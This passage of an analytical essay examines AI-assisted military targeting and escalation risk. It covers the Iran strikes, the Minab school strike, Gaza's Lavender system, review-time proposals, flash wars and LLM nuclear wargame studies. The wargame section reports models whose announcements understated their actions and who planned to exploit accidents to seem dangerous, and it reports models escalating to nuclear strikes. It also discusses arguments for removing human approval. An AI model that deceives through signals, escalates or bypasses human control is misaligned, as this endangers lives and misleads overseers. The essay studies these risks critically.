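Officials have openly confirmed that AI helped. Admiral Brad Cooper, who by then led Central Command, said in March that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). Hegseth later told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (ABC17 News). A Central Command spokesman told Manson that AI did the first screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verifying it (*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026).

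None of these officials named the software. The best evidence of what was used is a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in a lawsuit against Musk's company xAI. Stanley stated that AI had helped the military "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", and Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed the document's authenticity. According to Just Security, the declaration describes xAI's Grok model working inside Maven. The reports that Anthropic's Claude was central to the campaign rely on Manson's unnamed sources.

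Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds 'kill chain' in US attacks on Iran*, reports an estimate that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from acquiring the target to completion. This more dramatic claim has even weaker support, because it comes from one think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates and Akita does not explain how anyone there could have timed the strike to the second.

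A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each target can't be worked out from that rate, because many people worked at the same time and planners had probably picked many of the targets long before the war. The number of people checking matters more. Twenty people on duty around the clock, as many as in the exercises, could give each of 1,000 targets about 29 minutes of one person's time for all five steps. With 2,000 people, each target could get 48 hours. Cooper and Hegseth said that humans decided, but not how many people checked the targets or how long they had.

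### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

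The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to American reporters. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, summarises their account. American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change by 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

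If this account is right, the staff had time to check the target. Somebody could have looked at a recent photograph in a few minutes. The evidence had existed for about seven years, the building could not move, and no weapon was coming from it. On the opening day of a war, an attacker has a reason to hit many targets at once, before aircraft and missile launchers scatter, but that reason hardly applies to a walled compound.

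How much AI contributed is still unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Both could be true. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the article, which also lists old intelligence and cuts to the office that works to protect civilians as factors. Just Security cites earlier reporting that suggested commanders had bypassed warnings about the outdated intelligence, which would mean that a check worked but people ignored it.

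### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had taken part in the war in Gaza. The officers described a system called Lavender that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quote one officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human".

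The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to check independently that each target was lawful. The 20-second figure therefore remains an allegation, though a detailed one from an officer who says he did the job. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military mostly described what its rules required, while the officer described what he says he did.

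The officer also seems to have had more time than he used, judging by his figures. If "dozens" meant 36 targets, checking them for 20 seconds each took 12 minutes a day. At ten minutes each, he would have finished in six hours. But more targets were waiting. Another officer said, "the targets never end. You have another 36,000 waiting." Clearing 36,000 would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, and 6,000 hours at ten minutes. Longer checks would have let some militants keep fighting or move. That is a real military disadvantage, but a different one from letting a missile land, and commanders could decide how much of it to accept.

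### The case for speed

Some targets force a quick decision because they move. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but crews could fire and drive off before an aircraft arrived. Investigators could not confirm afterwards that the aircraft had destroyed any launchers. A launcher that is about to fire also forces the side it threatens to decide quickly, because the enemy will fire first if that side waits.

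Faster software can give people more time in these cases. In an invented example, a launcher will stay in place for 30 minutes, and staff need 28 minutes to collect the data, choose an aircraft and pass on the target. That leaves two minutes to check whether it might be a fuel lorry and who lives next door. If software cuts the 28 minutes to eight, they have 22 minutes for those checks. The radar aircraft that gave a ship's captain an extra minute and a half had the same effect.

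General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some of that information could have been evidence that a target was wrong. So there is a good case for using AI to search for reasons not to attack, and this doesn't require attacking faster.

There is much less reason to rush a strike on a building than on a target that is about to move or fire. A headquarters could put urgent targets in a fast queue and everything else in a slow one, where staff could use the time AI saves to check each target again. A commander who measures success by targets per day will be tempted to put everything in the fast queue.

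### Fast warning and slow interpretation

AI can also speed up warnings that an enemy is preparing to act. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that such warnings may arrive faster than leaders can work out what they mean. When China held large military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, sensors could count the ships and aircraft but could not show whether China was sending a political message, applying pressure or preparing for war.

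Leaders can respond before settling that question. They may move forces as a precaution when they are only 20% sure of an attack, which can set off the mutual alarm that Schelling described. A faster warning can lead them to take that precaution hours earlier, even if the explanation comes no sooner. With quicker analysis of the U-2 photographs in October 1962, Kennedy would have learned of the missiles sooner, but he still would not have known why Khrushchev had sent them.

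RSIS suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI warning: whether the other side will see the response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it rules out other options. A government could wake its analysts and order more satellite passes at once, for example, but wait before sending ships to sea. The questions separate responses that must be fast from those that only feel urgent, but they would not help a government that faces a real surprise attack and needs its ships at sea.

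### Should people get out of the way?

Hill and Gerras think people's attempts to stay in control will damage fast systems. They compare officers to two characters in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the women can't keep up, so they hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and hats. Their supervisor sees that none got through unwrapped and orders the belt to go faster.

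Hill and Gerras argue that officers who fall behind will approve recommendations in batches, accept them without checking, or change the software's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. In each case, a human remains only nominally in the loop. Each delay also makes later decisions more out of date, especially when many drones and sensors have to act together. Hill and Gerras conclude that machines able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that a machine designed to account for risks to people might even make more compassionate decisions than a rushed officer.

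Hill and Gerras's account of how people behave under pressure is convincing, and the Gaza officer's testimony fits it well. Whether their conclusion holds depends on who sets the pace. In a saturation attack the enemy sets it, and the defender can't slow it down. In Gaza and at Minab the attacker's own headquarters set it, and could have slowed down or assigned more people to check targets. Hill and Gerras also cite no trial in which removing the person led to fewer wrongful attacks.

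They do cite a finding that people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. If the same happens with military targets, people may approve an attack more readily because software recommended it, even when they have plenty of time.

Sam White, also of the War College, wants commanders to set in advance the confidence level the software must reach before it acts automatically. White would require near certainty in an ambiguous crisis and less in defence against a fast attack. Commanders would also pick some machine-made plans at random and have staff reconstruct the reasoning by hand. These random checks seem more useful than the threshold for planned strikes. A confidence threshold would have done little at Minab, because software can assign high confidence to a match between a building and a database entry that is years out of date.

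A National Defense University essay by Annett (2026), *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes switching between a human in the loop and a human on the loop as the pace and the risk of escalation change. This is sensible if someone decides in advance what triggers the switch. Otherwise, humans will tend to supervise least at the busiest moments, whether or not the speed is necessary.

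### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In its April 2026 paper *Hands on the Trigger*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require a pause of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack. The requirement would apply by default to attacks on people and on "platforms" such as vehicles and ships. Commanders could waive the pause when a mission required doing so, but would have to notify Congress. Defences such as Trophy, which intercept incoming munitions, would be exempt.

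ARI bases the number on three pieces of evidence. Research on drivers taking over from automated cars suggests that people understand almost nothing in under three seconds and gain less from each extra second after about seven. Research on telling friend from foe suggests that delays of around ten seconds are harmful. ARI also cites the 2003 Tornado shootdown, which it says took under ten seconds.

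The driving study by Lu and colleagues provides little support for five seconds in particular. It tested three seconds and seven but nothing in between, and viewers' understanding of the traffic kept improving until at least seven. The ten-second figure comes from position updates that arrived late. The old data made identification worse, but this does not show that a person with current data does worse by thinking for ten seconds.

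The Tornado is also an awkward example because the crew that shot it down probably had about a minute to decide. ARI also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, which is an argument against a five-second minimum. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, so the exemption for defences against incoming munitions, which relies on the same classification that a person is supposed to check, would probably have covered the shot.

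The rule would have changed little in Gaza or Iran. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target would have taken four times the five-second minimum. At that minimum, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. Unless Congress specified that each target counts as a separate recommendation, officers could approve a list of 50 after a single pause. The rule also would not ensure that officers use the pause to look at the information on the screen.

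ARI accepts some of this. It calls five seconds a minimum, not an ideal, and says operators also need training, better displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The rule would matter most for weapons that could otherwise attack without a human decision, such as a drone that hunts for vehicles. Human approval would become the default, and a commander would have to justify removing it. This benefit comes from requiring a decision, so it would be much the same with a minimum of four or eight seconds.

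### Is five seconds enough to verify a target?

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

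"Feasible" generally means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law sets no fixed time for a decision. A crew facing an incoming missile may do everything feasible in five seconds by checking the missile's speed, its course and the reply to a radio query. Staff who have had a building on a target list for months can look at new images, ask who uses the building, and check whether another agency has recorded a change. If they approve the target in five seconds and nobody else has made those checks, they have probably not met the duty.

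The time spent on final approval matters less if others have checked the target properly. A commander who confirms a target in five seconds may be acting lawfully if three analysts examined it that morning. Even five minutes spent reading the file may teach the commander nothing if it repeats an old mistake. A lawyer reviewing the strike would have to look at the whole process, and a log showing that someone pressed "approve" would be poor evidence of how the target was checked.

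Choosing to go faster also does not obviously reduce what is feasible. If a headquarters plans 1,000 strikes for one day with enough staff to check 200, it can postpone the other 800 unless waiting would put it at a serious military disadvantage. If choosing speed did reduce what is feasible, an army could weaken its own legal duty just by tightening its schedule.

Several Senate bills address parts of this. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require AI systems used in attacks to make no more errors than trained human operators, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain results to a person for review. But Just Security notes that the bills don't specify how much time and information a reviewer needs. For fixed targets, it might work better to require certain evidence than a minimum review time. If a rule had barred anyone from approving a building as a target without a photograph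 from the past month, someone at Central Command would have had to look at a picture of the football pitch.

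## When fast systems face each other: escalation before anyone can talk

When a Patriot battery mistakes a jet for a missile and fires at it, the jet does not fire back, and the crew can switch the battery off before it makes another mistake. But if both sides have automated their weapons, a mistaken shot may trigger return fire within seconds, which may trigger more fire from the first side. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", meaning fighting that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. He warned of it in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). No known war has begun this way, so the evidence comes mostly from a stock market crash and from simulations.

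### How a flash war would unfold

Scharre argues that competition may push militaries to hand over more decisions to machines than they would like, because a force that keeps people in the loop might lose to one that doesn't. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he recalls Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Neither side can test its software against the enemy's, so the two systems would first interact in a crisis.

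An invented encounter shows how this could go wrong. Two navies have armed drone boats patrolling 500 metres apart.

1. One boat swerves to avoid floating debris and heads towards the other side's boats.
2. Two seconds later, the other side's system classifies this as an attack and fires.
3. Two seconds after that, the first side's system fires back at the boat that shot and at the one beside it.
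4. After 30 seconds both fleets are firing, and the supervisors ashore are still reading the first alert.

Both systems have done what their designers intended, which was to protect their own boats.

How fast the fighting grows depends on how strongly each system returns fire. Suppose the exchange starts with one shot, each system answers every shot it receives with 1.5 shots on average, and each reply takes two seconds. The 15th reply, 30 seconds in, would consist of about 440 shots, if the boats still had that many. If a supervisor stopped the firing after 10 seconds, the last reply would consist of only about eight.

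If each system answered each shot with 0.8 shots instead, the firing would die out in the same 30 seconds. The same would happen if one side answered with 1.5 and the other with 0.5, because each pair of replies would multiply the fire by 0.75. A flash war therefore requires growing replies as well as speed, and one cautious side can sometimes prevent that growth. But this works only against an enemy that is reacting, because the cautious side would lose its boats in a planned attack.

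Scharre thinks people are better at this kind of caution, because a crew will roughly understand an ambiguous order to defend itself but not start a war. Modern AI can interpret such orders too, but nobody knows how two AI systems would interpret each other under fire.

Keeping people in the loop may not be enough either if they are too rushed to question the software. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton give the example of an AI warning that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan. If commanders on both sides simply approved what their systems recommended, the exchange would take minutes instead of seconds, but the systems would still determine its course.

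### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's main precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% at its worst point and then recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists the final findings they released that September.

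The trouble began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4 billion, on a day when prices were already falling. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund's software was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly tried to resell them. With few other buyers, they sold largely to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

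This trading made the original seller's software sell faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the software sells 900 in the next. If the trading firms double the volume to 20,000 by passing contracts among themselves, the software sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared. The software sold more when volume was high, as if the market could absorb more, but much of that volume came from firms trying to resell the contracts it had just sold.

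By 2:45:28 p.m., fewer than 1,050 orders to buy E-minis remained, less than 1% of the number that morning, according to the regulators' report quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no sale could go through (IFM, 2011). Prices then steadied and began to rise.

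The original seller's software kept selling as the market rose, until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This suggests that feedback between the machines contributed more to the last part of the fall than the sale alone. Most people can't work out what is happening in five seconds, so the five-second pause probably helped mainly by interrupting that feedback and giving buyers' orders time to accumulate.

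The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause ultimately led to the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee also thought five seconds might be too short after major news. People would then need time to learn what had happened, and interrupting the machines would not be enough.

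The pause covered only one product, so individual shares kept trading, some for a penny. Regulators quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report* noted that many firms had their own automatic pauses. These were not coordinated, and each firm that stopped trading withdrew its buy orders, leaving even fewer buyers for everyone else. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades, a remedy that has no equivalent in war.

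Regulators responded by adding circuit breakers, or automatic trading halts, for individual shares. Market-wide circuit breakers for large falls already existed, but none triggered on 6 May. They triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

### Who would call a pause in a war?

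A financial exchange can halt all trading at once because every trade goes through its computers. Two enemies have no such shared authority, and Scharre says there is no good way to "call timeout" in a war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise the problem but think a treaty could partly solve it. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If that measure rose too quickly, every AI system on both sides would pause or scale back its attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

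They point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as evidence that such cooperation is possible. Its inspectors can count chemical shells and watch workers destroy them, but a circuit breaker would be a few lines of software, which a government could show to inspectors and replace the same day. The two sides would also have to agree that the threshold had been crossed, using different sensors while each was probably trying to jam the other's.

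The pause could also reward an aggressor. If one side seizes an island in ten minutes and the breaker then stops the fighting, the defender cannot take the island back during the pause. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the measure to detect subtler kinds of aggression and the treaty to allow proportionate defence. They also accept the risk of short-term defeats for defenders in order to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. A government that had just lost an island would probably find this hard to accept.

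Leaving defences switched on would make a pause much easier to join. In an invented example, each side loses 5 if both pause and 50 if both keep fighting. If only one pauses, it loses 70 and the other loses 20. Let *q* be the chance that the other side will pause:

expected loss from pausing = 5*q* + 70(1 − *q*)

expected loss from fighting on = 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

Pausing is better only if *q* is above about 57%. Suppose a side that pauses its attacks can still shoot down incoming missiles and drones, so that its loss if it pauses alone is 55 instead of 70. Pausing is then better if *q* is above 25%, so a government could pause even if it mostly distrusted its enemy.

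A country can also limit its own systems without a treaty. For example, it could program its drone boats to fire no more than ten shots a minute unless a person approved more. A pause by one side is more likely to calm a spiral in war than in a market, because it gives the other side fewer shots to react to. When trading firms stepped back on their own in 2010, they removed buyers and made the fall in prices worse. However, a side that pauses in war exposes itself to much greater danger than a trading firm does.

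### Where machine speed sets the pace

Faster decisions speed up a conflict only if deciding takes up much of the time between one attack and the next. The table below uses example distances and speeds to compare machines that decide instantly with people who take five minutes. It assumes that each side waits for an attack to arrive before replying.

| Attack | Time to arrive | With five minutes to decide | How much faster machines make it |
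|---|---|---|---|
| Command to software already inside an enemy network | 1 second | 5 minutes 1 second | About 300 times |
| Drone 1 km away, flying at 50 m/s | 20 seconds | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 16 times |
| Cruise missile 300 km away, flying at 300 m/s | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 21 minutes 40 seconds | 1.3 times |
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 1.2 times |
| Army brigade a day's drive away | 24 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes | Hardly at all |

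A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyber operations and between forces that are already close together. Even in cyber operations, attackers may need weeks or months to get into an important network, and once they have used that access, they may not be able to repeat the attack. Two sides could launch all their prepared attacks within seconds and then have little left to use.

The main objection to this comparison is that a government may not wait for the attack to arrive. If it automated launch on warning, it could respond perhaps a minute into a missile's 30-minute flight, making a nuclear exchange much faster. But a government with submarines at sea could still wait, while a drone boat under fire at 500 metres could not.

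A fast conflict could also start a slower one. If an automated cyber exchange spread into the computers that support nuclear warning, the country that relies on them might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. Missiles would still take half an hour to arrive, and leaders would spend that time trying to understand an exchange that had lasted a few seconds.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame to explore these problems and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players represented the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a future crisis where armed forces relied heavily on automated systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

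Raising the level of autonomy is a risky way to send a message, because it leaves the sender less time to notice the response. Wong's team also thought machines might be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals to de-escalate. But this was a single exploratory game in which people had to imagine how the machines would behave. It helps readers picture accidental escalation but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

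### Language models in a nuclear crisis

More recent simulations let AI systems make the decisions. Most use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear war. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

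*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer contest between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had each pair play six games and each model play itself once, for 21 games in all. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

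On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward counted as 175, a first limited nuclear strike as 450, and threatening to destroy the enemy's major cities as 850.

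Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. The wins and losses in the table exclude self-play.

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
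| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. The median of the highest point it reached in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne calls it "Jekyll and Hyde", but its average action under a deadline was about the same as Claude's. The deadline seems to have removed an unusual restraint rather than made GPT-5.2 more aggressive overall than its opponents.

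Opponents did badly when they had come to expect that restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the 15th and last turn. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", so it made a limited nuclear strike and won.

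None of the three models made a concession in 329 turns, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they chose 45 times. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above the level of a first strike, Payne's two counts put the figure at 18% and 14%.

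### What the nuclear game measured

Payne counted deadlines in turns, so the models had at least as much time to think on the last turn as on the first. The game tested what a model does on its last chance to act, not what it does with ten seconds to decide. It therefore provides little evidence about speed, but some about whether replies escalate, the other condition for a flash war.

The scenarios with and without deadlines also had different stories. In one with a deadline, the prompt included a warning that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In another, losing meant the end of the regime, and all options "must be considered". The scenarios without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

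The rules rewarded escalation too. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A side that made a concession would normally have lost territory and gained nothing. People in bargaining experiments also leave their moves until just before a deadline, but they need an agreement to win anything. In Payne's deadline games, the side that was ahead had no reason to agree to anything, and the other side could win only by fighting harder.

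Random accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, once, on turn 4 of the scenario where it was told to strike first.

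A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents across the 21 games and objects that they could only make an action more violent. Real accidents can also weaken an attack, as when a missile fails to launch. The post also criticises headlines based on Payne's finding that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. By its count, even the most aggressive model made moves at that level or above in at most 11% of its turns. Both figures can be right, because a single such turn puts the whole game in the 95%. But Payne's category includes every action valued at 450 or more, so the 95% may also include games where a side threatened cities without using a weapon.

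The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 went from winning none of four games to winning six of eight, but if the deadline made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The change in its actions is more convincing than the change in its wins, because Payne could observe those actions turn by turn.

One of Payne's games is evidence that a spiral of escalation is not inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, though one side slowly lost territory throughout. When Claude played itself, one side had won by turn 7. Whether two automated forces are stable or dangerous may therefore depend on which systems face each other, and a government can choose only its own system.

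### Did the models or the game cause the escalation?

Payne suspects that training models to give answers people rate as helpful and harmless partly explains why GPT-5.2 was reluctant to escalate until defeat was otherwise certain. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie add that games between AI models show how the models behave, not how human leaders would.

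League and Dawson (2026), two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the games themselves may cause the escalation. In their game, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

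This fits Payne's results fairly well, since his rules also gave the models something to win. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the goals or the free choice of moves caused the difference. They propose a few hundred games with a single model, changing one of these factors at a time. If the goals turn out to be the cause, armed forces should worry, because commanders normally give their systems an objective.

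Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios, put each nuclear-armed state in the role of decision-maker, and asked every question five times. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

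Some versions of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This made GPT-5.2 choose a nuclear threat or strike only 4.2 percentage points more often, so alarming words alone probably don't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's deadline games. The comparison is rough, though, because the models in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios faced no opponent and made only one move.

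The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game that changes only the language the models use, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A government that tested its system once, in one language, could badly misjudge how that system would respond to an enemy.

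### Could machines negotiate a halt?

Two computers could exchange offers much faster than two governments could. If one exchange took a tenth of a second, a crew's 30 seconds of decision time would allow 300 rounds, while governments could not complete even one. Each side would still need a reason to believe the other's offers.

Payne's game gives some reason to doubt the signals that AI systems send in a crisis. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time when the stakes were low. But when it took more serious actions, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases, so an opponent that had learned to trust it would usually have underestimated those actions. When an accident happened, only the side responsible knew it was an accident. That side could say so, but the other side couldn't check, and some models planned to use the confusion to seem more dangerous.

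The game was a poor test of negotiation, though. According to Payne's detailed description of a turn, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had acted, so neither could accept an offer before the next move. Proposing a ceasefire also required a player to stop its own military activity first, and the list of moves had no option to offer to stop on the condition that the other side did too.

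Models do propose such deals when they have the chance. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, the models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they suggested cooperating on certain conditions.

An offer would be more believable if it came with an action the other side could see. Suppose two forces each have 100 drones over a border and take turns withdrawing them. One pulls back five, and the other confirms this by radar before pulling back five of its own. A side that cheated would gain an advantage of only five drones. If each withdrawal took 20 seconds, both forces could withdraw completely in just over 13 minutes. The computers could agree on the plan in a fraction of a second, but each side would have to wait for the drones to move before it could confirm that the other was complying.

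The machines would also need authority to stop. Governments could grant it in advance, much as they do with authority to fire, and limit it to narrow promises, such as not shooting in one area for 60 seconds. Leaders could use that minute to decide what to do next. Each side would also need to know that an offer came from the enemy's command and not from a hacker or a rogue unit. Digital signatures could establish this, but only if the two sides had exchanged the necessary codes before the crisis.

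In theory, the two programs could read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to do this can cooperate even when each would otherwise gain by cheating. For example, a program could be written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Enemies are unlikely to try this with weapons, because the code would reveal how to defeat the weapons and neither side could be sure that the other's weapons were running the code it had read.

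An enemy can exploit any rule for accepting an offer. If a certain message makes a drone force hold its fire for a minute, an attacker will want to send that message just before attacking. Keeping defences active would limit the damage, as it would in a pause agreed by treaty. The problem is hardest to solve in cyber operations, where automation adds the most speed. Nobody can watch an enemy withdraw from a computer network, and software that has stopped attacking looks much like software that is waiting to attack again.

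## Gaining time: hotlines, advance notice and agreed rules

Two automated forces could agree to a halt only if, before the crisis, their governments had exchanged codes and settled what each signal meant. Human leaders need similar preparations. Since the Cuban missile crisis, governments have tried to communicate faster, warn each other before some attacks and launches, and agree on how their crews should behave when they meet.

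### The hotline of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, a standing direct link between governments, and it opened at the end of August. It carried only text, though films show it as a red telephone. Operators on each side typed messages on teleprinters in their own language, and the receiving side translated them. A leader writing a message could consult advisers first and was less likely to be misunderstood than one talking through an interpreter. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

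The hotline machines sent about 66 words a minute, so a 200-word message took three minutes and a 2,500-word letter would have taken 38 minutes. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 had taken about nine hours to send, decode and pass on.

The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. McNamara later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that staff had to connect it to the White House that morning. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days.

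The most useful message was probably the one Johnson sent on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy was sending carrier aircraft towards it. Officers on nearby Soviet ships could have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and about an hour later Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. The message shortened the time needed for identification, because Soviet officers no longer had to guess why the planes were flying.

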